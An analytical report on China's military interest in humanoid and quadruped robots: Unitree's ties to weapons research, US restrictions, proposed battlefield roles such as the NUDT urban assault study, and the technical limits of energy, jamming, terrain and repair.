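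In October 2022 Unitree and five other robotics companies signed an open letter, which ANYbotics published as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. The other signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. The companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, or to help others do so (Fortune, 2022). They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". The letter exempted existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, according to ZME Science. It set up no procedure for checking whether the signatories kept their promises.

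Armed Unitree robots appeared on Chinese state television less than two years later. In May 2024 a broadcast from a joint exercise with Cambodia showed the company's B1 quadruped. In an August 2026 Reuters investigation, Martina describes a modified B1 firing a mounted assault rifle. Kharon found the logo of another model, the Go2, on a rifle-carrying robot in a PLA video from April 2025. In July 2025 a vocational college in Chongqing showed two more Unitree quadrupeds at a military training exercise, one with a rifle and the other with a rocket launcher. Students, teachers and a military training team had prepared the demonstration together.

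The videos show Chinese troops using Unitree robots, but not where the troops got them. The Go2 costs $1,600, and a vocational college could help turn a robot dog into a weapon. In 2023 US Marines attached a rocket launcher to Unitree's Go1, which isn't evidence that Unitree supplies the Marine Corps. All the armed robots in this footage are quadrupeds, and neither Kharon nor Reuters reports a Unitree humanoid with a weapon or in a PLA unit.

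Sales to universities are better evidence of a link. Kharon examined procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found at least eight university customers with government or military licenses for classified defense work. One of them, North University of China, has long done weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the letter, the university gave the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology". Unitree may never have seen those documents, particularly if the university bought through a dealer, but the university's name alone should have led anyone reviewing customers to ask questions. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also reported that Unitree had sold robots to Beihang University, which does missile and aerospace research, and to Chinese police for surveillance.

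In August 2025, Unitree said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications (Sun, 2026, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*). It also said that it had no business with military-affiliated parties, The Wire China reported. Everything Kharon and Reuters found is consistent with Unitree's claim that it didn't modify the robots. Its claim to have no military-affiliated business is hard to reconcile with the university sales, unless Unitree doesn't count a university with a weapons program as military-affiliated.

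Sun, a policy analyst, thinks Unitree's intentions hardly matter. In Sun's account, the government rewards successful technology firms with tax breaks, subsidies and official titles, and the firms sell to whichever universities place orders. In the first nine months of 2025, Unitree received 75.9 million yuan in tax incentives and earned 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue from research and education. In November 2025, the industry ministry made Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, a vice chair of the national committee on humanoid standards, whose members include a defense research institute and several universities with military ties. Sun found no mention of the military in the 364-page prospectus for Unitree's stock listing, which is consistent with the company never having had to sign a defense contract.

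Sun explains well how robots can reach weapons researchers without an order from above, but is less convincing in calling military use the default result for every successful company in a strategic field. Tax breaks and university sales are common in many countries, and Sun gives no example of a military requirement in a humanoid standard. The prospectus proves little either way. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation told Kharon that rules introduced in March 2025 would make it illegal for Unitree to disclose details of the PLA's use of its robots.

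Some evidence also suggests that the route works poorly. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defense economy at the University of California, San Diego, told Kharon that regulation, secrecy and the fear of foreign sanctions had for years limited cooperation between the PLA and private technology firms. State support has grown since, but the newspaper's appeal to move technology faster suggests that it has been moving slowly. Kharon found no proof of a direct sale from Unitree to the PLA. The robots in the videos most likely came through universities, dealers or other intermediaries.

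### American research in the robot dogs

Martina reported that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on much earlier work funded by the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Martina's sources were a former defense technology official and three researchers from the projects.

The US Army funded a research alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories from 2010 to 2020. In 2016 members at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearboxes from their robots and put motors in the legs. A bump on the ground barely turns a motor behind heavy gearing, but with lighter gearing it reaches the motor, and the controller can detect it from the change in current and adjust the step. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the approach further in Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot presented in 2019 that could do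 backflips.

Ben Katz designed Mini Cheetah's actuators, the motor units that drive its joints, and had published the details in a master's thesis some months earlier. Within six months Chinese companies were selling copies online. Katz told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Wang Xingxing's 2016 master's thesis had cited the MIT laboratory and the Pennsylvania work, and mentioned defense as a possible application of its findings.

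Unitree says it developed its motors, reducers and controllers independently. Joao Ramos, another former member of the MIT laboratory, said the company had copied Mini Cheetah's shape and structure but deserved credit for the engineering needed to mass-produce it. Both accounts can be largely true, because a company can design its own motors for someone else's layout. Reuters found nothing underhanded in this, since the Army program published its results openly to help the whole field.

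The investigation suggests that cheap manufacturing mattered more than the original invention. Ghost Robotics, an American company founded by one of the Pennsylvania researchers, has shipped about 1,000 of its military-grade quadrupeds, at more than $165,000 each. The US Army obtained a waiver in 2023 to buy two Unitree Go2s, on the grounds that no American product of satisfactory quality was available in sufficient numbers. Reuters could not establish whether the Army bought them. The investigation concerns quadrupeds, so it doesn't show that American military money paid for China's humanoids.

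### American restrictions

On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, after withdrawing a February version that had also named the firm. The Defense Department is barred from contracting with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and from buying their products through third parties a year later (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list*). Private American customers can still buy from Unitree, since the listing is not a general sanction.

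The title of the list suggests more than the law requires. A company can qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor" through an affiliation with China's industry ministry, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The ministry is civilian and deals with a large part of Chinese industry. The Pentagon's notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives this affiliation as one of the grounds for listing Qihoo 360, a security software company. The Pentagon called Unitree a contributor to China's defense industrial base. The listing is therefore good evidence of Unitree's ties to the Chinese state, but it doesn't establish that the company has sold robots to the PLA.

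The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio, took the second step on 28 July. It added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. An FCC (2026) fact sheet defines these as mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds. In its public notice, the FCC quoted a finding by US security agencies that foreign powers could take control of such robots remotely or use them to watch Americans. New models cannot get FCC authorization unless the Pentagon grants an exception.

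The rule formally applies to every foreign country, but lawyers widely understand it to be aimed at China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Models that are already authorized, including Unitree's G1, H2 and R1 humanoids, can stay on sale. The United States accounted for 13.3 percent of Unitree's revenue in the latest period covered by its prospectus, so the company could lose that market over time and still keep most of its business. China's commerce ministry called the rule discriminatory and threatened countermeasures.

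Neither measure does much to limit what the PLA can buy, since both restrict purchases and sales in the United States. Controls on parts could have more effect. In *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cheung (2025) listed components that Chinese robot makers still bought abroad, including high-performance AI chips and torque sensors, which measure the twisting force in a joint. According to Xinhua, Unitree now makes its own motors, reducers, controllers and lidar. Xinhua's list does not include AI chips, which a humanoid needs to process camera footage.

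## The military tasks proposed for humanoids

Chinese researchers, arms makers and military writers have suggested jobs for humanoids that range from guarding a gate to storming a building. A July 2025 article in PLA Daily, which Baptista quotes, argued that the robots' missions could eventually move "from supporting combat toward primary combat". An army can already use a quadruped, a ground robot or a small drone for most supporting jobs, so a humanoid is worth having only if its arms, hands and two legs are useful enough to justify the extra cost and complexity.

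### The argument over the human shape

The usual argument for humanoids is that people design buildings and tools for human bodies. Steps suit a human stride, door handles are at hand height, and tools have grips for fingers. A robot with human proportions could in principle use all of these without alterations, and it could switch jobs without new attachments. Juo-Min Chou, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Baptista that two hands and two feet "could, in theory, combine mobility, climbing and manipulation". Chou thought humanoids might become useful in buildings, tunnels and ship interiors if their balance, perception and endurance improved.

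Ships are probably the best example of a place that suits humanoids better than other robots. Crews climb steep ladders between decks, step over raised sills and turn hand wheels to open hatches, which is very hard for a tracked vehicle and awkward for a quadruped. The case for humanoids is weaker in ordinary buildings, because quadrupeds and some tracked robots can climb stairs, and several companies sell quadrupeds with an arm that can open a door.

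A robot with hands doesn't need human legs either. The Shanghai government says Centaur, the two-armed robot on wheels and legs, is meant for both heavy and delicate work. Similarly, an army that wants driverless trucks can build the controls into the truck, as Norinco did with its P60, although a humanoid might one day drive an unmodified one.

Walking on two legs also makes a robot less stable. A machine standing still stays upright as long as its center of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A quadruped walking slowly can keep three feet down and its weight over the triangle between them. A humanoid has to lift one of its two feet at every step, and its weight is higher up, so its motors must keep correcting its balance. Unlike a tracked robot, it falls over if the power fails.

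Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at UCLA, gave Baptista a different reason for military interest. He said that one of the most compelling reasons to build robots is to send them where people don't want to send humans, and that a robot can become expendable if losing it saves a life. This is a good argument for robots in general but not for humanoids in particular. An army that expects to lose machines will want cheap ones, so it has a reason to send a humanoid only where a simpler robot can't do the job.

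Chou said that quadrupeds and robots on wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy at scale than humanoids for simpler reconnaissance and supply missions. Unitree sold far more quadrupeds than humanoids in 2025, which fits Chou's view.

### From guard duty to obstacle clearing

Sentry duty is the mildest of the proposed tasks. Norinco advertises Fuxi for it, and NUDT's 2025 contest included identity checks and patrols on military bases. A humanoid at a gate could take a visitor's papers, scan them and hand them back. A card reader and a fixed camera can do nearly the same job on very little power, and a wheeled robot can patrol a paved base for longer than a walking one.

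The main military benefit of robot sentries would be to free soldiers for other work. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) gives the example of a platoon that clears a building and then must leave a squad behind to secure it, which greatly weakens the platoon for its next objective. In the survey's scenario, three to five small ground robots and five to ten stationary sensors, none of them humanoid, would replace the squad. The survey also warns that commanding a group of small robots differs significantly from commanding people or larger robots, and this problem would remain whatever the robots' shape.

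Supply work splits into transport and loading. Wheels are better for transport over any distance, and Norinco already offers a four-legged "wolf" for carrying supplies. Hands are more useful for loading and unloading, when someone has to lift boxes of different sizes and perhaps carry them upstairs. A humanoid could do this, but it would have to balance the load as well as itself.

None of the task lists for humanoids in Baptista's report includes recovering casualties, although hands matter a great deal in that task. Chinese military medics already practice it with other robots. Shi, Jin and Wang (2026), in PLA Daily's *无人智能设备嵌入“战场救护链”* ("Uncrewed intelligent equipment joins the 'battlefield rescue chain'"), described an exercise by the 967th Hospital of the PLA's logistics force. Simulated shelling kept ambulances away from the wounded. A drone with a thermal camera located the wounded,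 and smaller drones and robot dogs delivered supplies to stop bleeding and bind wounds. Two medics then approached on foot during a gap in enemy drone activity and decided whom to move first. The team used stretchers and an uncrewed vehicle to take the casualties to an ambulance.

In this exercise the robots searched and carried while people gave the medical care. A humanoid could in theory do some of that care, such as tightening a tourniquet or helping to roll an injured soldier onto a stretcher. But these are among the hardest tasks for a robot, because it would have to use a lot of force without worsening the injury. Drones were also a more pressing problem for the hospital than a shortage of staff. In an assessment the year before, drones had found its medical team, which had no effective way to stop them, and the training system counted several ambulances as destroyed.

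The PLA used a similar mix of machines at a joint medical exercise with Laos in Vientiane. Drones, a robot dog and a tracked vehicle helped to find and move simulated casualties, Xinhua reported on 9 September 2026. A Chinese participant said that people remained in the lead and uncrewed equipment assisted them.

For reconnaissance, a humanoid could open a closed door, move an object that blocks its view and look over furniture from head height, but its height also makes it easy to see. It would compete with aircraft as well as ground robots. European Security & Defence's *New equipment for dismounted urban combat* (2025) describes the Black Hornet, a tiny helicopter drone that a soldier controls from a tablet-sized device. It navigates by camera, so it can fly indoors and underground without GPS. The US Army bought one version in 2018, intending to equip every infantry squad, and later gave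 the maker a $91 million contract for its successor. The drone can't open doors, but unlike a full-size humanoid, it is small enough for a squad to carry.

Work with hazardous materials is a better fit. In a damaged chemical plant, a robot may need to close a valve, pick up a leaking container and use a tool left there, all designed for human hands. The robot can usually work slowly, and an operator can steer it from a safe distance. The US Army has included this task among possible uses for humanoids. But armies have long used tracked bomb-disposal robots with a single arm for similar jobs. According to Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025), the PLA used bomb-disposal robots in a joint exercise alongside drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking. A second arm would help when a robot has to hold an object while opening it.

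Obstacle clearing is closer to combat because the enemy often put the obstacle there and may be watching it. A humanoid could pull debris out of a doorway or use ordinary cutting tools. It would be much worse than an armored bulldozer at shoving heavy things aside, since it weighs little and tips over easily when it pushes at chest height. The PLA has tried other robots for lighter work. Militarnyi's *Chinese Military Tested Robotic Dogs in an Offensive* reports that in July 2025 Chinese troops used robot dogs and small attack drones to practice breaching defenses, reconnaissance and fire support.

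### The urban assault study

The most violent proposal comes from an August 2025 paper by researchers at NUDT's test center in Xi'an. In their scenario, six "combat robots", divided between two assault teams, enter an enemy-held building with ground troops and clear it floor by floor and room by room. The researchers based the force on equipment they thought could be available within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

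Urban combat is a fairly new subject for the PLA. According to Román García (2025), in *The People's Liberation Army and New Technologies in Urban Warfare*, the PLA historically preferred to maneuver around cities, and its doctrinal publications paid little attention to fighting inside them. Clearing a building is an obvious task for expendable machines because the first soldier through a door is in great danger.

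The paper is weaker evidence for humanoids than the headlines suggest. Baptista writes that the six machines are humanoids, robot dogs "or" unmanned vehicles, but doesn't say how many of each the researchers wanted. If the types are interchangeable, the plan could work without humanoids. The researchers may have intended a different role for each type, such as vehicles bringing up supplies and humanoids handling doors, but Reuters reports no such division.

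Baptista says the study "modeled" the assault force but doesn't give the method or any results. In military research, the word can mean a computer simulation of a battle, a scoring system, or a diagram of who does what. A simulation that counts losses needs estimates of how often each side hits the other, which depends on the weapons. The NUDT paper didn't specify the robots' weapons, so a detailed simulation seems unlikely, although the researchers could have used generic values.

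Another Chinese paper from the same year shows how a scoring system works. In *基于灰色聚类分析的城市进攻作战中有人/无人协同效能评估方法*, Liu, Liao and Hu (2025), at the Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, proposed a method for rating teams of people and uncrewed machines in urban attacks. They used the mission and the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to derive four categories of capability that such a team needs. They then applied gray cluster analysis, which sorts things into grades when the data are incomplete.

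In gray cluster analysis, an evaluator gives the team a value *x* on each indicator *j*, and a function *f* converts the value into a degree of membership, between 0 and 1, in each grade *k*. Each indicator also has a weight *w*. The team's score for a grade is

σ(k) = Σ w(j) · f(j,k)(x(j))

and the team receives the grade with the highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reconnaissance has a weight of 0.6 and firepower 0.4. A team's reconnaissance is two-thirds "good" and one-third "fair", and its firepower is two-thirds "fair" and one-third "poor". It scores 0.40 for good, 0.47 for fair and 0.13 for poor, so its overall grade is fair. If the evaluator raised the weight of reconnaissance to 0.8, the same team would be good.

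A method like this is useful for comparing several possible teams by the same standard. But it can't show that robots would take the building, because the grade depends on the weights and on values somebody has to supply. For machines that don't exist yet, those values are guesses. The same caution would apply to NUDT's study if it used a scoring system.

The NUDT paper also left out rules for opening fire and any account of how the robots would deal with civilians. If the rules required an operator to approve each shot, the team would need a working radio link in every room and enough operators to watch six machines. The robots also could not treat everyone they met on a floor as an enemy if civilians might be present. A concept paper can leave these details for later, but a unit could not train with the plan without them.

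Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gave Baptista the same time frame as the NUDT researchers. He did not consider humanoids practical battlefield systems today but said that in five to ten years "they could very well be". This agreement supports the estimate only slightly, because forecasters often give this range for technology that looks promising but isn't ready.

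### PLA Daily on "combat advantages"

In October 2025, two months after the NUDT study, PLA Daily published its commentary on the combat advantages of humanoids. OODA Loop reported that the byline was Li Qi, with no title or credentials. According to the commentary, the robots' humanlike structure suits "complex battlefield environments", and they could combine "tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence".

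Li's main evidence was Tiangong Ultra's win in the first humanoid half marathon, which Li took as proof that two legs are an advantage in places such as ruins and staircases. The race took place on the streets of Beijing on 19 April 2025, as Defense One's *China's military aims to harness the coming 'ChatGPT for robotics'* (2025) reported. A street race can show endurance and basic balance, but almost nothing about how well a robot can cross rubble. It also couldn't show an advantage over other designs, because no quadrupeds or tracked robots competed. The robot was also slow by human standards, taking more than two and a half times as long as the best human runner, who finished in 1 hour 2 minutes 36 seconds.

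Li could make a better case today by citing the obstacle races and the rescue contest of 2026, although comparing humanoids with robot dogs on the same course would be more useful.

The commentary also mentioned a Russian robot that could shoot guns. Shooting is a poor argument for the human form, since Chinese troops have already fired rifles from robot dogs. The claim about deterrence is weaker still. Deterrence requires convincing an enemy that an attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses, and no armed humanoid is known to serve in a PLA unit. "Tactical flexibility" is the most plausible of Li's claims. Chou said something similar, but qualified it with "in theory".

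Wang Yonghua, of the Academy of Military Sciences, was more careful in a commentary the following month. Wang wrote that humanoids still had unresolved problems with movement, perception and intelligence, and that widespread military use would require technical breakthroughs, lower costs and industrial-scale production. Wang expected humanoids to "stream onto the battlefield" only if those conditions were met.

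### The Taiwan video

On 29 December 2025, the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan, released an AI-generated video showing humanoid robots at war. An eagle turns into an attack drone, fish become warships, and wolves running through a forest become robot soldiers that storm a ruined city (Seibt, 2025, for France 24). The robot soldiers carry rifles (The Washington Times, 2025).

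The command released the video on the first day of Justice Mission-2025, a large exercise around Taiwan. Reed, Connell and Walberg found in *Creeping Closer* that the exercise gave more attention than earlier ones to psychological warfare and political messaging. Official posters showed missiles aimed at the island and carried the question of how Taiwan could seek independence against such an "overwhelming power gap". Like the posters, the robot soldiers in the video were meant to make resistance look hopeless, which animation can do without any real robots.

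The forces in the exercise were much more conventional. Reed and colleagues' timeline lists fighters, bombers, destroyers, coast guard ships, drones, rocket launchers and an amphibious assault ship, but no ground robots. The command also published what it said was footage of a PLA drone near Taipei, but Taiwan's defense ministry replied that no drone had entered its airspace.

Unofficial fakes have added to the confusion. In February 2026, *Are China's robot soldiers just AI fakes?* (Steinwehr, 2026) examined an AI-generated clip on X that showed about a dozen humanoids firing machine guns and changing magazines on a mountain shooting range. The clip is not evidence of a PLA plan or test, though viewers who had seen the official video may have found it easier to believe.

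### The robots in PLA training

PLA units and state media have published a lot about the uncrewed equipment the PLA uses in training, which is mostly drones, robot dogs and ground vehicles. The closest match to the NUDT scenario is a drill at an urban combat training base, which the state broadcaster CGTN reported in April in *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026). Drones and ground robots led the breach and assault in a mock city, with troops working alongside them. CGTN said this reduced the risk to soldiers and improved efficiency, but gave no figures. The report mentions robot dogs and unmanned ground vehicles, but no humanoids.

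State television had shown part of the same idea in August 2025. In the footage, armored infantry of the 83rd Group Army used video goggles and handheld controllers to steer ground vehicles armed with rocket launchers, according to Army Recognition's *China tests FPV controlled ground drones with rocket launchers*. Two months later, Chinese media showed robot dogs in a beach landing drill. That footage also revealed weaknesses in control, survivability and logistics, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese Military Tests Armed Robot Dogs and FPV Drones in Amphibious Drill*. These drills are better evidence of military use than the NUDT paper or the Taiwan video because soldiers were handling real machines, although the PLA chose what to show.

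The training reports may also help clarify what PLA Daily meant by robotic "combatants". On 9 August 2026, less than three weeks before the PLA Daily article, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) introduced a video of PLA Army troops training with robot dogs and drones. Its caption called the machines "Robot Warriors".

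## What fails outside a prepared venue

In early December 2026, Chinese state television showed prototypes of a "humanoid robot soldier" due to appear at the Zhuhai air show from 7 to 13 December. According to Guancha's *中国航展上，人形机器兵首次亮相！* (2026) ("Humanoid robot soldiers make their debut at China's air show"), which relays the television reports, the robot can crawl forward, place a tube of explosives and work with three robot wolves. It copies the movements of an operator wearing control equipment. The prototypes come in versions for engineering, chemical defense and reconnaissance. They are closer to PLA Daily's "combatants" than any robot at the Games, but they are still far from being a unit's regular equipment.

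Baptista describes humanoids as "energy-intensive and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations". Aaron Johnson, a professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that battlefields have many variables and challenge robots in unpredictable ways. Engineers can simulate stairs because they know what stairs look like, but nobody can list everything a robot might encounter in a shelled street.

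Hong Liu (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, makes a similar point in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* about the humanoids that performed at China's televised Spring Festival Gala. Liu thinks they have progressed from merely moving to moving stably, but notes that a stage is a controlled environment and that an engineering gap remains. Walia (2026), who works on robot simulation and learning, is more impressed. In *Terminator now*, Walia calls the hardware "already highly capable" and expects people to underestimate it because the robots' falls are funny. The hardware is strong, but some of the problems below have little to do with how well a robot moves.

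### Energy

A robot's endurance is the energy in its battery divided by the average power it uses:

t = E / P

The Paper gives 72 volts and 30 ampere-hours as typical for the batteries of today's leading humanoids, which is 72 × 30 = 2,160 watt-hours of energy. It also says that a military humanoid at full power usually lasts four to six hours, or even less. Draining a typical battery in four to six hours means using an average of 360 to 540 watts.

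This figure is low for hard work. Lifting a 70-kilogram robot up a staircase at 0.3 meters of height per second takes 70 × 9.8 × 0.3, or about 206 watts, not counting losses in the motors and gears or the power the computers use. Four to six hours therefore seems more plausible for steady walking than for an assault on a building.

Carrying a load shortens the running time further. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a 70-kilogram robot uses 150 watts for its computers, sensors and radio and 300 watts for walking. It would last 2,160 watt-hours / 450 watts = 4.8 hours. If it carries another 20 kilograms and its walking power rises in proportion to total weight, walking takes 386 watts and the robot lasts about 4.0 hours.

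The real loss would probably be larger. A motor needs more current to produce more torque, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so a knee motor producing 30 percent more torque wastes about 70 percent more energy as heat. Motors in a bent knee or a raised arm usually also draw current while the robot stands still, whereas a parked tracked robot uses almost no energy to hold its position.

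If the robot has to come back by the same route, it can use at most half of its battery on the way out, and less if it has to do anything on arrival. Cold weather also reduces the usable charge of lithium batteries.

A robot that works around the clock and lasts four hours per battery needs six charged batteries a day, or about 13 kilowatt-hours. The Paper asks whether a robot with half its charge left should change batteries or keep fighting, how troops would move heavy batteries safely to the front, and where they would recharge the empty ones. According to The Paper, an army could cope with these problems for a few robots but would find them much harder with large numbers. These problems matter less on a base with mains electricity, which makes sentry duty a realistic early job despite its modest value.

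### Radio links and jamming

The Zhuhai prototypes' communications equipment supports optical fiber, 5G and direct radio, according to Dahe Daily's *人形机器兵具备哪些过人之处* (2026) ("What sets humanoid robot soldiers apart"). In the demonstration, the humanoid crouched and waved the robot wolves forward. The newspaper attributes this to the communications equipment, so the wolves probably received an electronic message and the wave was for the audience.

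Any link adds delay, and the robot keeps moving during it. At 2 meters per second, a robot travels 6 centimeters in 30 milliseconds, the limit China Unicom promised at the Games. In half a second it travels a meter, far enough to walk off a landing before the command to stop arrives. People also need about a quarter of a second to react to what they see, which adds 50 centimeters even if the network adds no delay.

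Walia writes that a sprinting robot must correct its balance within milliseconds, so the software for this has to run on the robot. In *RPL* (2026), a study of walking over difficult terrain, a computer on board a Unitree G1 updated the robot's movements every 20 milliseconds. An operator can then choose the direction while the robot controls its own footing.

Copying a person's whole-body movements is harder. The robot's weight is distributed differently from the operator's, so copying the operator's steps exactly could tip it over. Guancha reports that the Zhuhai robot reproduces 100 percent of the operator's movements, while Dahe Daily says it reproduces almost all of them. Dahe Daily's account is more believable, because the robot's software almost certainly has to adjust the leg movements to keep it balanced.

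Delay is a nuisance, but jamming can break the link altogether. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency the robot is listening to, and the link fails when the noise drowns out the operator's signal. In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of distance. The ratio of jamming to signal at the robot is then

J / S = (Pj / Po) × (do / dj)²

where Pj and Po are the power of the jammer and the operator's transmitter, and dj and do are their distances from the robot. If the operator is 500 meters behind the robot and an equally powerful jammer is 100 meters in front of it, the jamming is 25 times as strong as the signal. The problem gets worse as the robot approaches the enemy, which is the main reason for sending a robot in the first place. Walls between the robot and its operator weaken the signal further.

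Radios can resist some jamming by switching frequencies rapidly or using directional antennas. Optical fiber can't be jammed, but a cable can snag on rubble or break, and one trailing through several rooms would restrict where the robot could go. 5G needs working base stations, which an enemy can jam or destroy. Wu lists jamming, network intrusion and electromagnetic pulse weapons as the main threats to humanoids that rely on radio. Replacing the radio with a cable wouldn't stop a strong pulse from damaging the electronics inside the robot.

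Engineers must also decide what a robot should do when it loses contact with its operator. It can stop, go back the way it came, or continue its task. A robot standing still in a street is an easy target, and going back requires it to know where it is and notice if the route has changed. Continuing requires the most autonomy. Jamming therefore encourages designers to let the robot make more decisions itself, even if they would prefer to keep a person in control.

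Perception matters more when no operator is there to catch the robot's mistakes. An operator watching a video feed can see that what looks like a floor is a sheet covering a hole, and steer the robot around it. For a military task, the robot needs more than a map of the ground, because it may also have to recognize a door, a tripwire or a wounded person in smoke or darkness.

Such software needs a powerful onboard computer, which uses electricity and requires AI chips that Chinese makers still buy abroad. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report by a German research institute on China, finds that the industry depends on chips and software from the American company Nvidia. The robot in *RPL* also used an Nvidia computer. An army could stockpile chips, but planning for tens of thousands of autonomous robots that depend on a part its main rival controls would be risky.

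### Rough ground and unfamiliar objects

Humanoid robots have quickly become better at walking over obstacles. Researchers measure this by counting how often a real robot gets across using a policy trained in simulation. *STEP* (2026) used a Noetix E1, a Chinese humanoid with 23 powered joints and a camera that measures distance. The robot attempted each of five tasks 20 times, and succeeded only if it finished standing steadily without human help. *TAGA* (2026), which trained a humanoid to look at the terrain it needed to see, tested each obstacle with five attempts. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) tested each combination of terrain and gait with ten.

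*RPL* had the strictest test. Its G1 had to cross a 50-meter course in both directions, with a 20-degree slope, two kinds of stairs, and stepping stones 25 centimeters across with 60-centimeter gaps. Any misstep ended the run.

| Study | Test on a real robot | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| *STEP* | Stairs, platform, gap, stepping stones and backward stairs | 98 of 100 |
| *TAGA* | Stairs, high platforms, narrow beams, gaps up to 1 m | 5 of 5 on each |
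| *TAGA* | Stepping stones, 1.2 m gaps | 4 of 5 on each |
| *Hiking in the Wild* | Climbing stairs | 10 of 10 |
| *RPL* | Whole 50 m course | 6 of 10 |

Much of the large gap between the results for *STEP* and *RPL* may come from the length of the test. If a robot has a 98 percent chance of getting past each obstacle, and failures are independent, its chance of passing 20 in a row is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. For 50 obstacles it is about 36 percent. A robot clearing a building would meet dozens of steps, thresholds and pieces of furniture, so a failure rate that looks negligible in a laboratory could stop most missions.

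The tests also include few trials. A robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of almost 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After five successes out of five, that rate could be as high as about 45 percent. *RPL* recorded three successes in five runs without a load and three in five with a 2-kilogram load, but five runs each are too few to tell whether the load made a difference.

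The best outdoor evidence comes from *SSR* (2026), in which an AgiBot X2 walked 1.3 kilometers through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a reset or a misstep. That is 0.54 meters per second, a slow walk. In an earlier experiment described in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid called Nadia crossed 5.3 meters of rough ground at 0.079 meters per second, about a ninth of the speed the thesis estimates for a person. The ground was different, so the two speeds give only a rough measure of progress. Still, *SSR* shows that a humanoid can keep going over varied ground for longer than most laboratory tests last.

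Other studies went beyond flat, solid surfaces. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) reports that a full-size humanoid called Oli crossed loose gravel and turned on a spiral staircase unlike any in its training. *TAGA* included outdoor trials in poor light. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (Ly, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated humanoid, running the software a real robot would use, completed an 85-meter course in 18 of 20 attempts. The simulation is useful for finding software faults, but it wasn't a field test.

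Some successes also depended on arrangements that would be awkward in combat. The robot in *Hiking in the Wild* had separate policies for stairs, platforms and running. It had to stop and stand still before switching between them, which would be dangerous at the foot of a staircase in a firefight. The robot in *STEP* climbed and descended stairs backward without a view behind it, which could help in a retreat. But those steps were only 15 centimeters high, and *STEP* cautions that the result doesn't show the robot can reconstruct terrain it hasn't seen.

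Stairs and platforms also stay in place and bear the robot's weight, while rubble may shift or give way. An enemy that learned what made the robots fall could string wire across a doorway or pour oil on the steps. This is partly why Johnson's point about unpredictability is stronger for war than for a disaster site, where nobody is looking for the robot's weaknesses.

Handling objects is further behind. In *RPL*, the G1 bent down, picked up the 2-kilogram load and carried it across the course. The system included a headset for teleoperation, so the test is better evidence of walking with a load than of autonomous use of the hands. To open an unfamiliar door, a robot must find the handle, grip it, turn it, pull or push the door, and keep it open while walking through. If each of the five steps worked 95 percent of the time, the robot would get through 77 percent of the time, but it could fail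 every time if the door were locked or had a round knob.

### Damage and repair

According to The Paper, a military humanoid would have to withstand water, dust, shocks, falls, electromagnetic interference and bullets. Unreliable machines would add to troops' problems. For example, a robot that breaks down in a corridor blocks it, and someone may have to go in to recover or destroy the machine.

Small damage can matter as much as a broken leg. If a fall bends a camera mount by one degree, the measured position of an object two meters away shifts by about 3.5 centimeters, which could be enough to make the robot put its foot over the edge of a stepping stone. The joints may still work perfectly, and a quick inspection might miss the problem. Repair crews would need sensor calibration equipment as well as spare motors.

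A bullet through a lithium battery pack can cause a short circuit and a violent fire or explosion, according to The Paper. Solid-state batteries would reduce the damage but could still burn. The Paper recommends extra protection for the battery and strong armor for the rest of the robot, since a humanoid is conspicuous and likely to attract concentrated enemy fire. Armor adds weight, which shortens endurance, and a bigger battery to compensate would need more armor.

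The case for armor depends on the robot's price. The Paper puts military humanoids at hundreds of thousands of dollars to more than a million, and concludes that armies can't treat them as disposable. This is a problem for Hong's argument about expendable robots. A much cheaper humanoid with little armor would fit that argument better but break more often.

Maintenance is still a new subject even for civilian humanoid robots. Yang (2026) interviewed an official of the national committee on humanoid standards for China Electronics News. In July, the committee presented its progress on a safety framework meant to cover a robot's whole life, including operation, maintenance and retirement. Common standards could eventually make parts and repairs easier to manage, but they don't provide the mechanics or spare parts themselves.

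### Security of commercial robots

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (September 2025) reported that the Unitree G1 robot sent information about its condition to servers in China every five minutes. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the robot did not notify its operator of these transfers, which included data from several kinds of sensors. They also judged the G1's security design to be the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

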